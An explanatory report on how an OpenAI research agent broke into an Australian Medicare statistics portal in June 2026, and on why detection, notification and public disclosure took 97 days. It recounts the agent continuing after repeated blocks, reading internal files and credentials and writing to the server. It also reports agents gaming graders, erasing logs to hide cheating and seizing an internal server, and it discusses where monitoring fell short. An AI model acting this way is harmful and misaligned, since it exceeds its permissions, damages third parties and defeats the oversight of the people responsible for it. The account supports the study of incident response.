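# The delay between the June 2026 Medicare portal breach by an OpenAI agent and its disclosure in September

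## What happened between 18 June and 24 September 2026?

In June 2026 an AI system that the American company OpenAI was running for its own research broke into an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had a written record of the break-in by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the site. The public learned of the break-in on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it to reporters in New York.

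Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

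### Medicare, the portal and the agent

Medicare pays all or part of the cost when people in Australia see a doctor, and a companion programme, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, lowers the price of prescription medicines. Together with a dental scheme for children, they cost over 52 billion Australian dollars in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the national audit office, ANAO. The government agency Services Australia makes the Medicare payments and also runs Centrelink, the country's welfare payment service.

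These payments produce statistics, such as how often doctors bill for a particular service or how much the government spends on a particular drug. Services Australia publishes the totals on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service ("the portal"). According to NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), an Associated Press story, the portal is popular with researchers and academics. Visitors did not need their own account to use it. Each figure is an aggregate of many people's claims, and no line in a published table represents an individual patient.

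An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps by itself. A person gives it a goal. The agent takes a step, such as opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, often without anyone approving the steps along the way. This matters for what happened in June because when a website refuses an agent's request, the agent may respond by looking for another way in.

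The task that led to the portal was internet research into public spending on medicines, for which OpenAI's research team used an internal model on 18 June, according to the transcript of Albanese's remarks in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's account of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the episode within "internal training and evaluation". Developers give a model tasks during training so that they can adjust it according to how well it does, and during evaluation so that they can measure its performance. The two descriptions are consistent if the medicine research was one of these tasks, in which case OpenAI may have had no particular interest in the findings.

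The agent also lacked the safeguards typical of publicly released models, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The reconstruction draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, and it is the best single source for the order of events.

### The break-in

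Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to access non-public medical data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute compiles national statistics on health and welfare, so it is an obvious place to look for spending figures. The agent then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am Canberra time on Friday 19 June.

That may not have been the only attempt on the Institute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, pointed to public records of agents probing the Institute in May and June, along with two American sites, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA. Transluce linked the activity to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI, and said the agents were using real attack techniques during routine data retrieval. OpenAI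 replied that much of this seemed to overlap with cases it was already investigating. It did not confirm any particular attempt, but its reply is consistent with what the tabled documents record about 19 June.

The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, so it tried other ways to get the information. One of them took it beyond what Services Australia had meant to publish, and it read both public and non-public files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. The file was trivial, but creating it went further than reading because it changed something on someone else's computer.

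Other Australian sites were also involved. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reported that OpenAI later named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June. By 10 October, OpenAI had issued a notice about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents.

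### What the agent reached

OpenAI was more specific about the "non-public files" in its email of 10 September. It said the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and had obtained a list of files. This is technical information about the website, not medical records, but an attacker might find it useful because it reveals something about how the system works.

Two parties, one more independent than the other, have said that the agent reached no patient data. OpenAI wrote in the same email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The review also found no evidence that the model deleted data or gave itself continuing access. OpenAI was well placed to know, because it ran the agent and could search the records of its runs, but it also had the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

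The Australian government reached a similar view by examining its own systems. On 24 September, Albanese said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" and that the available evidence pointed to no broader compromise of Services Australia's network. A forensic investigation was still under way, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Marles was more definite the same day. Xinhua quoted him as saying that no individual's medical data "was accessed here" and that the system "has not been in any way compromised".

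The second statement is hard to reconcile with the agent having read internal settings and written to the server. The first is better supported, mainly because the portal exists to publish totals. To reach patient records, the agent would probably have had to get from the portal into another Services Australia system, and neither the company nor the government reported any sign that it had. Outsiders could not check this because, when Martin wrote on 25 September, neither side had released the logs of what the agent did.

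The files that the agent wrote were disputed for several days. Albanese, passing on advice from Services Australia, had said that the agent wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), published within hours of the press conference, noted that OpenAI's public statements did not corroborate this. A day later Martin offered an innocent explanation. Since at least 2018 the portal had saved an image in a temporary folder each time a visitor asked for a chart, so the files might have been chart images. Archived copies of the site's code also suggested to him that the agent might not have needed to break in, because the portal sent visitors to an entrance that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

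OpenAI's email resolved most of these doubts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that ministers had released it by 29 September. It showed that the company had acknowledged the test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. The company had also described a security flaw that let the model do much more on the server than request a report, and Services Australia's security staff had confirmed on 15 September that a flaw existed. So "breach" is a fair word for what happened. There is still a small mismatch, because Albanese spoke of "files" and OpenAI of a single test file. Chart images could explain the difference, or Albanese may have been speaking loosely.

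### The dates and the arithmetic

During this period, Canberra was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and 14 hours ahead of New York. Several events happened in the early morning in Australia, when it was still the previous day in the United States, and published accounts often mix Australian and US dates. The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
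|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| Wednesday 12 August | Latest possible date of OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| Tuesday 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
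| Thursday 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Albanese made his announcement after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He told reporters that he had objected to the delay and to OpenAI making contact by emailing a public mailbox. He also announced a taskforce, led by his department, to review the incident and consider whether the government's processes suited such incidents. The government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to bring in the Australian Federal Police.

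The 97 days divide into three intervals, each of which depended on different people. The detection interval, from the breach to OpenAI's own record of it on 12 August, lasted 54 days, counting from 19 June. The notification interval, from that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September, lasted 29 days. The publication interval, from the email to the Prime Minister's announcement on 24 September, lasted 14 days. OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days, about six-sevenths, and the Australian government for the rest.

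Many reports give 84 days for the time between the breach and the email. Novaknown put that number in its headline, and Bot Mutiny arrived at it too, by counting from 18 June to 10 September. Albanese himself used both of those dates in New York, so the count is an easy one to make. But 18 June is the American date of the breach and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. In Canberra the two events fell on 19 June and 10 September. In San Francisco they fell on 18 June and 9 September. Either way the answer is 83. (By coincidence, 84 is correct for something else, the day on which a person at Services Australia first looked at the email.)

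The Associated Press story that NPR carried contains a larger error, reporting that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July. The official transcript gives the date as 18 June, and OpenAI's apology also places the events in June. Using the July date would make the delay seem a month shorter.

The total length of the first two intervals is more certain than the length of each. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review, which searched the records of past agent runs for unauthorised actions. According to Information Age's summary of the tabled documents, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and may have done so earlier. The detection interval was therefore at most 54 days, and the notification interval at least 29. An earlier date would shorten the first interval and lengthen the second by the same number of days.

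Other statements by the company narrow the range. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the BBC the company learned of the breach in August. If that is right, OpenAI learned of it on 1 August at the earliest. Detection would then have taken 43 to 54 days, and OpenAI would have known for 29 to 40 days before it wrote to Services Australia. Bot Mutiny paraphrases the company as saying "mid-August", which would favour a date close to the 12th and a notification interval close to 29 days.

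## Why did nobody notice the breach for almost eight weeks?

Either OpenAI, which ran the agent, or Services Australia, which ran the portal, could have noticed the breach in June. OpenAI stored a record of the agent's actions, but there is no sign that anyone read it at the time. The company found the breach in August because it was searching old runs after a more serious incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

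### What OpenAI was monitoring in June

The run that reached the portal was routine. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement of 28 September, in which the company explains that it gives its models tasks from a broad collection of research questions so that they learn to find and interpret published information. This task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Few people would expect such a question to lead to a break-in, so OpenAI's staff had no obvious reason to follow the agent's progress.

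The model also lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Some of those safeguards, such as the standing instructions a public model receives with every task, make harmful actions less likely. Others check what the model is doing and flag anything dangerous. If the second kind was missing from this run, records of the agent's actions would have gone into storage unchecked.

OpenAI had some monitoring of its research systems. The best evidence is OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which describes several earlier signs of trouble (dates are in US time). Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, and saw one agent exchanging messages with others through an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced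 it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert followed when the software server stopped working, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the May and June episodes. US congressman Greg Casar went further in a letter to OpenAI, complaining that it had let evaluations continue after both alerts. His complaint is fair for the 27 June alert, but after the second alert OpenAI took the server offline and did not resume its cybersecurity tests until 7 July, although the pause was evidently too short to fix the problem.

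The May observation is the most relevant of these signs because it came more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. From it, at least one team at OpenAI learned that agents were getting around restrictions to finish their tasks. The two alerts came after the breach, concerned other runs, and arose from trouble inside OpenAI's own network. An agent researching public spending needed the internet to do its job, and if it misbehaved on someone else's website, OpenAI might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. That last point is an inference, but it fits the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about that breach until a week after it happened, and judged the company's monitoring inadequate.

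The monitoring that OpenAI applies to public use of its models would probably have caught the Medicare agent. After the Hugging Face breach, the company ran its automatic review system on a set of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour, including the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to public use. OpenAI's test is weaker evidence about the Medicare run, because the company chose runs that it already knew to be bad, and those agents attacked systems over several days, which is easier to spot than one detour during a search for statistics.

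OpenAI can also justify the missing safeguards more easily in the Hugging Face case, where it had switched some of them off on purpose to measure how well the models could hack. Answering a question about skin medicines does not require switching off safeguards.

Automatic grading may also have helped hide the breach. In training, a program often scores the agent's answer without checking how the agent got it. In one example from the technical report, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, copied the hidden original and received a high score. OpenAI has not reported how it scored the Medicare run, but if it graded only the answer, the break-in would not have affected the score.

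### The search through old runs

OpenAI confirmed in its September statement that the Hugging Face breach prompted the retrospective review. The company reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity to identify other affected organisations, and in mid-August it found the activity on Australian government sites. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026), a news agency report, also describes the review as a response to the Hugging Face breach.

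On 20 July, about a month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The internal record of 12 August came roughly three weeks later. A search for other victims can hardly have started before 20 July, so more than half of the 54-day detection interval went by before anyone was looking.

A search of this kind starts with the transcripts a developer has stored, which can include the agent's written reasoning, actions and final answer. OpenAI reviewed all three, according to its technical report. The reasoning is especially useful because it often shows what the agent was trying to do. In the Hugging Face investigation, some agents had tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from graders, but they discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning.

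Reviewers then have to decide what to search for, which is difficult. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in the training runs behind the Hugging Face breach involved looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. The company notes that a capable agent should sometimes find a shortcut. An agent that tries a different page when one fails to load is doing its job, and a search that flagged every such case would make the serious ones hard to find. After the Hugging Face breach, reviewers had real examples to work from, and OpenAI reports that hindsight improved its recall, the share of relevant cases that a search finds.

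The next step is to go through the transcripts, and there are far too many for people to read. Information Age's account of the tabled documents puts the review at "billions" of runs. Someone reading one run a minute, without sleeping, would need about 1,900 years to read one billion. OpenAI therefore uses AI models to help with the review. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October the models were working through about 50 petabytes of data (50,000 terabytes) on around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. OpenAI had warned that the work could take months. These figures are from October, and the search that found the Medicare run in August may have been smaller.

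Finally, someone has to examine what the search has flagged and work out whose system the agent entered and what it did there. The first answer can be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no sign that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But its statement of 28 September, as Gibson reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from the agency. The statement also says the model ran commands and wrote "files", in the plural, as Albanese had said. By 28 September, OpenAI had known about the incident for more than six weeks.

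Searching old transcripts finds incidents late because someone must first have a reason to look. Even a serious case may go unread until the search reaches it, whereas a monitor that checks each action as it happens can alert staff while the agent is still running, or stop the agent. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is hard to say when the company would have opened the Medicare transcript without the Hugging Face breach, or whether it would have at all.

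### What Services Australia could see

Much less is documented about the government's side of the delay in detection. Information Age's timeline of the tabled documents lists no action by Services Australia before 11 September, when its staff found OpenAI's email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not written. Kwon had an interest in presenting the email as useful, and he could not have known everything the agency's security staff had seen. Still, the suggestion is easy to believe because the agency had not raised an alarm in 12 weeks.

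None of this shows what the agency's monitoring recorded in June. The portal may have logged the agent's activity but nobody checked the logs, or the logs may have held too little detail to show anything odd. The early hour probably doesn't explain why the breach went unnoticed, because the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock.

More likely, much of the visit looked normal. Novaknown noted that the portal required no login and that Services Australia counted journalists and the general public among its intended users. Security monitoring often compares a user's activity with how that user normally behaves. An employee's account stands out, for example, if it suddenly logs in from another country and opens unfamiliar files. Without accounts, monitoring has much less to compare a visit with.

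A request's network address may not help much either. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents fetched statistics through browsing and download services run by other companies, so the institute would have seen those companies' addresses. In its statement, OpenAI does not describe its agent using such services at the Medicare portal. Even a request that plainly came from a program would not have been suspicious on its own, since researchers commonly use programs to download large numbers of tables.

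The agent left some signs. The portal blocked it several times, but public websites refuse requests all the time, often because a visitor has made a mistake or a search engine has tried to load a page that no longer exists. The agent also wrote data to the server, but this may not have stood out among the chart images that the portal routinely saved.

Two state agencies had a related problem. In New South Wales, the public crime map run by the Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research gives visitors' browsers the credentials they need to request data. An OpenAI model used the map to make requests that returned internal settings and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. Both systems would have received credentials they were built to accept. OpenAI says its own review also found these cases.

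This largely explains why nobody noticed the agent's first requests, but it explains less well why nobody noticed what came afterwards. An ordinary visitor to the portal asks for a table of figures and does not run commands or read the site's program files. Security staff can monitor a server for such commands and file access, even when the incoming requests look ordinary. Kwon told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Close monitoring of the server would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

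Services Australia may have watched the portal less closely than its more sensitive systems. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, quotes Marles comparing the portal's protection to a fence that the agent climbed, while the country's most sensitive information "sits behind a fortress". The portal does not process individual claims or payments (International Business Times, *An OpenAI Agent Broke Into An Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Protecting the systems that do so first is a sensible use of limited staff, but it makes an intruder on a less important site more likely to go unnoticed.

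Jha also points to the age of the agency's technology. Agencies are responsible for managing the risks to their own systems, and a 2025 audit found that Services Australia relied on multiple ageing ones. The audit was about how the agency protects its clients' privacy, so it does not show that the portal's monitoring was out of date. The flaw was not especially hard to confirm. Once the agency's security staff knew from OpenAI's email where to look, they confirmed it in four days, including a weekend.

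## Why did OpenAI wait four more weeks, and why did it write to a public inbox?

OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts, and wrote to a public inbox because its staff thought of the breach as a technical matter. That view partly explains the choice of inbox. Wanting more facts explains why OpenAI did not write on the day it found the breach, but not why it took at least 29 days.

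### Between the record and the email

OpenAI has published little about what it did in those 29 days. Information Age's timeline of the tabled documents has no entries between the internal record of 12 August and the email of 10 September. The documents come from the government's files, so they would probably include any earlier call or message from OpenAI, but they would not show the company's internal work.

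OpenAI said in its statement of 28 September that it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation first and tell the government everything at once (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It now thinks it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

Before disclosing the breach, OpenAI had to establish from the transcript which system the model had entered, what it had read there and whether it had left a way back in. OpenAI also had to decide which cases were serious enough to report. Smalley and Greig mention a "disclosure criterion". The company said its models' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet this criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access". The Medicare run must clearly have met a criterion like that, since the public has no access to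 a website's internal settings.

A month is not especially long for investigating an intrusion, and the Australian government's own forensic investigation was still under way two weeks after OpenAI's email. But OpenAI could have warned Services Australia while it carried on investigating. Services Australia's staff found the flaw still there on 15 September, so anyone else who came across it during the notification interval could have used it too. OpenAI may have been the only organisation in a position to warn the agency. The delay also risked the loss of evidence, because organisations often delete old logs to save space, and Services Australia's records of 19 June were 12 weeks old by the time it had a reason to look at them.

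OpenAI also had at least one chance to raise the matter in person. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, reports that Sam Altman met Richard Marles in September and, by Marles's account, said nothing about the breach. Any date in September falls at least 20 days after OpenAI's internal record. Altman may have known and chosen not to bring it up, or nobody may have told him, which would fit what the company later said about its internal communication. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in October and sent Jason Kwon instead. The committee therefore could not ask Altman whether he had known.

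### What the email contained

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am Canberra time, which was 9.42 am in San Francisco, so the odd hour probably means nothing. The address was one that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems, and its staff checked that inbox once a day.

*Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) quotes much of the five-paragraph message from a copy that an ABC reporter, Cam Wilson, had posted online. OpenAI began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity". It then explained that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and named an affected page.

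OpenAI then plainly admitted what the model had read and written, which were the central facts of the break-in. Anyone who read as far as the description of the flaw would have learned that an OpenAI model had been on the server and changed something there.

The denials were more cautious. OpenAI wrote only that its review had "found no evidence" of access to personal information or credentials. That caution was justified, because the company's later statement did list credentials. This weakens the case for waiting. OpenAI had waited so that it could give a fuller account, but the account it sent was still wrong about credentials. That error matters to a security team, which needs to quickly replace any password or access key that someone may have taken.

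OpenAI ended by recommending that the team responsible for the portal investigate the flaw and decide what to change. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and to supply evidence "as available". Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The message was signed "OpenAI Security Team", with no individual's name.

Landymore compares this to a burglar who writes to assure a family that he stole nothing and to recommend new locks. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a burglar means to break in and OpenAI had not told its model to do so, but it fits the tone. In the passages Landymore quotes, OpenAI does not apologise or use a word such as "breach", "incident" or "unauthorised". It describes the flaw as something for Services Australia to deal with, and its own part as discovering it.

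*Ironia OpenAI*, an article on the Romanian news site HotNews, reported that an AI system had written the email (Stoian, 2026). If so, that could also partly explain the impersonal wording, but OpenAI would still be responsible for when and where it sent the message.

### A vulnerability report about a break-in

OpenAI's email had the form of a vulnerability report, which alerts a system's owner to a flaw. But the events it described warranted an incident notification, which is sent when someone has entered the system without permission. Security teams receive both kinds of message, and the two can look alike.

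Website owners routinely receive vulnerability reports. Independent researchers, students and security companies look for flaws in other people's systems, and many organisations publish an address for reporting them. Many of these reports are trivial or mistaken. Technical staff usually read them, check whether the flaw exists and how serious it is, and fix it if it does. By custom, the finder keeps quiet in the meantime, and many finders allow the owner 90 days before they publish the details. That deadline puts pressure on the owner to fix the flaw. Reporting a flaw is a favour to the owner, and custom sets no deadline for the finder to do it.

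An incident notification reports something that has already happened. Its readers need to find out when the intruder got in, what they took and whether they are still there. Technical staff have to preserve logs before anyone overwrites them. Managers and lawyers also need to know, because the organisation may have to warn other people or, if it is a government agency, inform a minister. The sender needs to act quickly because the system's owner cannot respond until it is told. Legal reporting deadlines, where they exist, are often set in hours or days.

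The Medicare case had features of both. The portal did have a flaw, and OpenAI was right to report it. Some of what the agent did resembles the work of a legitimate security researcher, who will often prove a flaw is real by creating a harmless file and reading it back. A member of OpenAI's security team who read the transcript may have recognised this pattern. But a careful researcher tests a system with the owner's permission, or within rules the owner has published. This agent was looking for spending figures on skin medicines, had no permission to test anything, and kept going after the portal blocked it.

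The form of the email seems to have affected how Services Australia handled it. According to Information Age, the agency's security staff began on 11 September by "triaging the notification", or sorting it by urgency. On Monday 14 September they started to check whether the flaw was real. That day the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The email, which the agency had received four days earlier, stated that OpenAI's model had read internal files and written to the server.

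OpenAI is only partly to blame for that, because the facts were in the email for the agency's staff to read. But the email opened by describing a flaw, ended by recommending that the agency investigate it, and went to an inbox for reports of flaws, so staff who handle such reports every day would naturally treat it as another one. If OpenAI had opened by saying that its model had entered a government server without permission in June, they would have had a much better reason to alert their superiors immediately.

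### Kwon's explanation

Kwon testified to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. He began by apologising, and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better (Bot Mutiny, quoting the Guardian). His phrase is a little softer than "not authorised", which OpenAI used in its statement of 28 September, since a model can stay within its developer's instructions and still lack the website owner's permission.

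Committee members asked why OpenAI had emailed a public inbox. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation," and said they wanted to reach their "technical counterparties". In hindsight, he thought it would have been more appropriate to tell government officials directly. He also said internal communication about the breach "could have been much better".

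Information Age quotes Kwon as saying of the delay that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He called the situation novel and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He accepted that the company should have told them "much sooner". Pearlman reports that OpenAI now intends to notify affected parties immediately.

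This account has a good deal in its favor. OpenAI's staff had found that an agent came across a flaw while doing research, and they had found no human attacker or intention to do harm. They wrote to the agency's security team at the address it provides for such reports. The message reached the right people in under 36 hours and was specific enough for them to confirm the flaw within four days. Calling a minister's office early, before the company could explain what its model had done, might have caused alarm without helping anyone fix the portal.

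The scale of the review may also have mattered. A company with more than 100 organisations to notify is likely to use a standard form and look up each recipient's published security contact, and it may hold letters until it has worked through a batch of cases. This is speculation, and OpenAI has not said it worked this way, but it would explain the email's tone and address, and perhaps some of the delay.

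The claim that staff saw only a technical situation is harder to accept because OpenAI conducted the retrospective review to find other victims after the Hugging Face breach, and it found one in the Medicare portal. The situation was also not entirely new by August. The company had known about Hugging Face since 20 July and had seen how serious such a breach could be.

OpenAI also publishes a policy for reporting flaws that its systems find in other people's software. Staff who saw the breach as a flaw might have consulted it, but Kwon didn't mention it in either of the reasons he gave. Such a policy would still be a poor guide for telling a government that the company's own model had been inside a government server.

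OpenAI had contacts in Canberra, and Kwon did not claim otherwise. In August 2025 the company told staff at the industry department in confidence that it would open an Australian office, and invited the minister to comment, according to an email the department released under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026). The following month OpenAI asked for a meeting between Kwon and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, according to the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief*. The company's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region was also listed to attend. Gallagher is now also the minister for government services, which makes her responsible for Services Australia.

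OpenAI's government relations staff had these contacts, while its security staff had the transcript of the Medicare run. Kwon's remark about internal communication suggests that the news did not pass easily between the two groups. If the security team handled the breach alone, it would naturally have written to another security team, and Altman might well have met Marles without knowing about the breach. This explanation is more ordinary than concealment, and the email supports it, since a company trying to hide the break-in would not have described it to the agency in writing. But it is a weak defence, because a company whose agents have started breaking into other people's systems needs to make sure that such news reaches someone who can call the government.

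Kwon's two reasons are also in tension. If OpenAI saw the flaw as a routine technical matter, it could have reported it within days, because the recipient mainly needed to know where the flaw was. Spending a month assembling the facts suggests that OpenAI was treating the breach as a serious incident, and one would then expect a detailed account addressed to someone senior. Instead, it sent a short report of a flaw. Different people may have made the two decisions, or the same people may have changed their minds, but Kwon did not explain how they fit together.

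### Albanese's two objections

Anthony Albanese had raised both the timing of the notification and how OpenAI had sent it with Altman nearly two weeks before the hearing. The two men spoke in New York, where Albanese also described the breach in his speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese told reporters that he had conveyed "Australia's extreme concern" to Altman, along with his disappointment that "it took the company way too long to inform the Government", and he called the manner of the notification unacceptable (Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

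OpenAI's reply that day was much cooler in tone than its later apology. Still using the language of the email, a spokesperson told reporters that the company had notified the organisations and was providing technical information to help them "address potential security vulnerabilities". Four days later OpenAI was calling the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The earlier wording lends some support to Kwon's claim that people at OpenAI thought about the breach in those terms, although a company might also choose such language because it sounds less serious.

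Kwon gave a reasonable explanation for sending the email to security staff, and he conceded that officials should have heard directly. He did not explain why OpenAI relied on a single message to a general inbox. OpenAI could also have contacted a senior technical person, such as McDonald, or the Australian Signals Directorate, which Services Australia alerted once it had confirmed the flaw. It could also have telephoned to check that someone had read the email.

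The public inbox added little to the delay. The email sat there for about 35 hours, compared with at least 29 days between OpenAI's record and the email. Albanese's complaint about the channel is better understood as a complaint about how seriously OpenAI treated the breach. A government expects to hear about an intrusion into one of its servers from a person who can answer questions, particularly when executives of the company responsible already meet its ministers.

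Kwon conceded the point about timing but explained it less. Wanting more facts is a reason to wait a few days, perhaps a week, to check that the transcript means what it appears to mean. By OpenAI's own later reasoning, the company knew enough to send a preliminary warning well before it knew everything. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Orr was speaking for a competitor about a hypothetical case, so his answer is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done, but it suggests that another developer did not consider a few days an unreasonable standard.

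OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing when a reviewer first understood that the model had entered a government server, when the security team told anyone senior, and how long the finished email waited for approval. The investigation did take up most of the notification interval if reviewers only understood the run in early September, but if they understood it on 12 August, OpenAI could have sent the email that week.

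## Why did the public learn of it two weeks after the government was told?

News of the breach moved slowly inside the government. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on the second day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. But the Prime Minister's office did not hear of it until around 19 September, nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese announced the breach five days later.

Much of this account comes from emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, formally presented to parliament on 23 November, making them public. Information Age reports that she did so after a request from Fatima Payman, a Western Australian senator who left the governing Labor Party in 2024. The messages are good evidence for the order of events because officials wrote them at the time, but they are weaker evidence of motives because people often settle delicate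 questions by phone.

The 14 days divide as follows.

| Stage | Dates in September | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The email waits in the inbox | 10–11 | 1 |
| Services Australia checks the claim | 11–15 | 4 |
| The news travels to the Prime Minister's office | 15–19 | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office knows, but the public does not | 19–24 | 5 |

### The inbox

Security staff found OpenAI's email on Friday afternoon, during what they called a "daily sweep" of the inbox, about 35 hours after it arrived before dawn on Thursday. If they had checked at the same time on Thursday, they should have found it in under 12 hours. Presumably nobody checked that afternoon, or somebody checked and overlooked it. If so, OpenAI's choice of inbox accounted for about half a day of the delay, and the agency's own lapse accounted for another day.

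A daily check was reasonable for an inbox that was not set up for emergencies. Services Australia gives the address on its web page *Report a cyber security system risk*, where it invites the public to report weaknesses in its online systems. It promises to confirm receipt within five business days and, if it confirms the risk, to reply within 21.

The same page also tells readers not to use it to report cyber-attacks, and directs them to a form on the Australian Signals Directorate's website instead. If OpenAI had used that form, the Directorate might have heard about the breach on 10 September, rather than from Services Australia on 15 September. Using email instead of the form may therefore have delayed the news reaching the Directorate by up to five days, although the email was unread for less than two of them.

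OpenAI has a partial excuse, because a cybercrime reporting form is awkward for a company that needs to describe what its own agent did. Once Services Australia's staff had read the email, they could have forwarded it to the Directorate themselves, so the agency was responsible for most of the delay from Friday afternoon onwards.

### Checking the claim

When an agency receives a report in a public inbox, its staff first validate it, meaning they check that the flaw exists. The sender may be mistaken, or may be impersonating a well-known company to trick staff into opening something harmful. Services Australia asks people who report a weakness to include the steps for reproducing it.

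Information Age dates the start of "initial validation" to Monday 14 September, almost three days after staff first read the email. Analysts in the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre continued the work overnight. On Tuesday the agency confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

Validation took about a day once it began. The operation centre is staffed around the clock, so the agency could have handed it the email on Friday afternoon and probably had an answer by Saturday night, about three days sooner. The penetration testers might not have been available at the weekend, but an agency can call people in when it thinks a problem is urgent. Nobody did, probably because the email looked like an ordinary report of a flaw.

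The agency handled the repairs better. By Monday it was working on "remediation and security hardening", which means fixing the flaw and tightening other settings that an attacker might exploit. Starting before it was certain of the flaw made sense, because the work would have done little harm if the report had been wrong.

### Reaching the Prime Minister's office

Services Australia alerted the Signals Directorate on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. TechCrunch could find no clear reason for the delay, according to Bot Mutiny. The tabled messages have since shown that the email sat unread, a weekend passed, and staff spent a day checking the flaw, which accounts for most of the five days.

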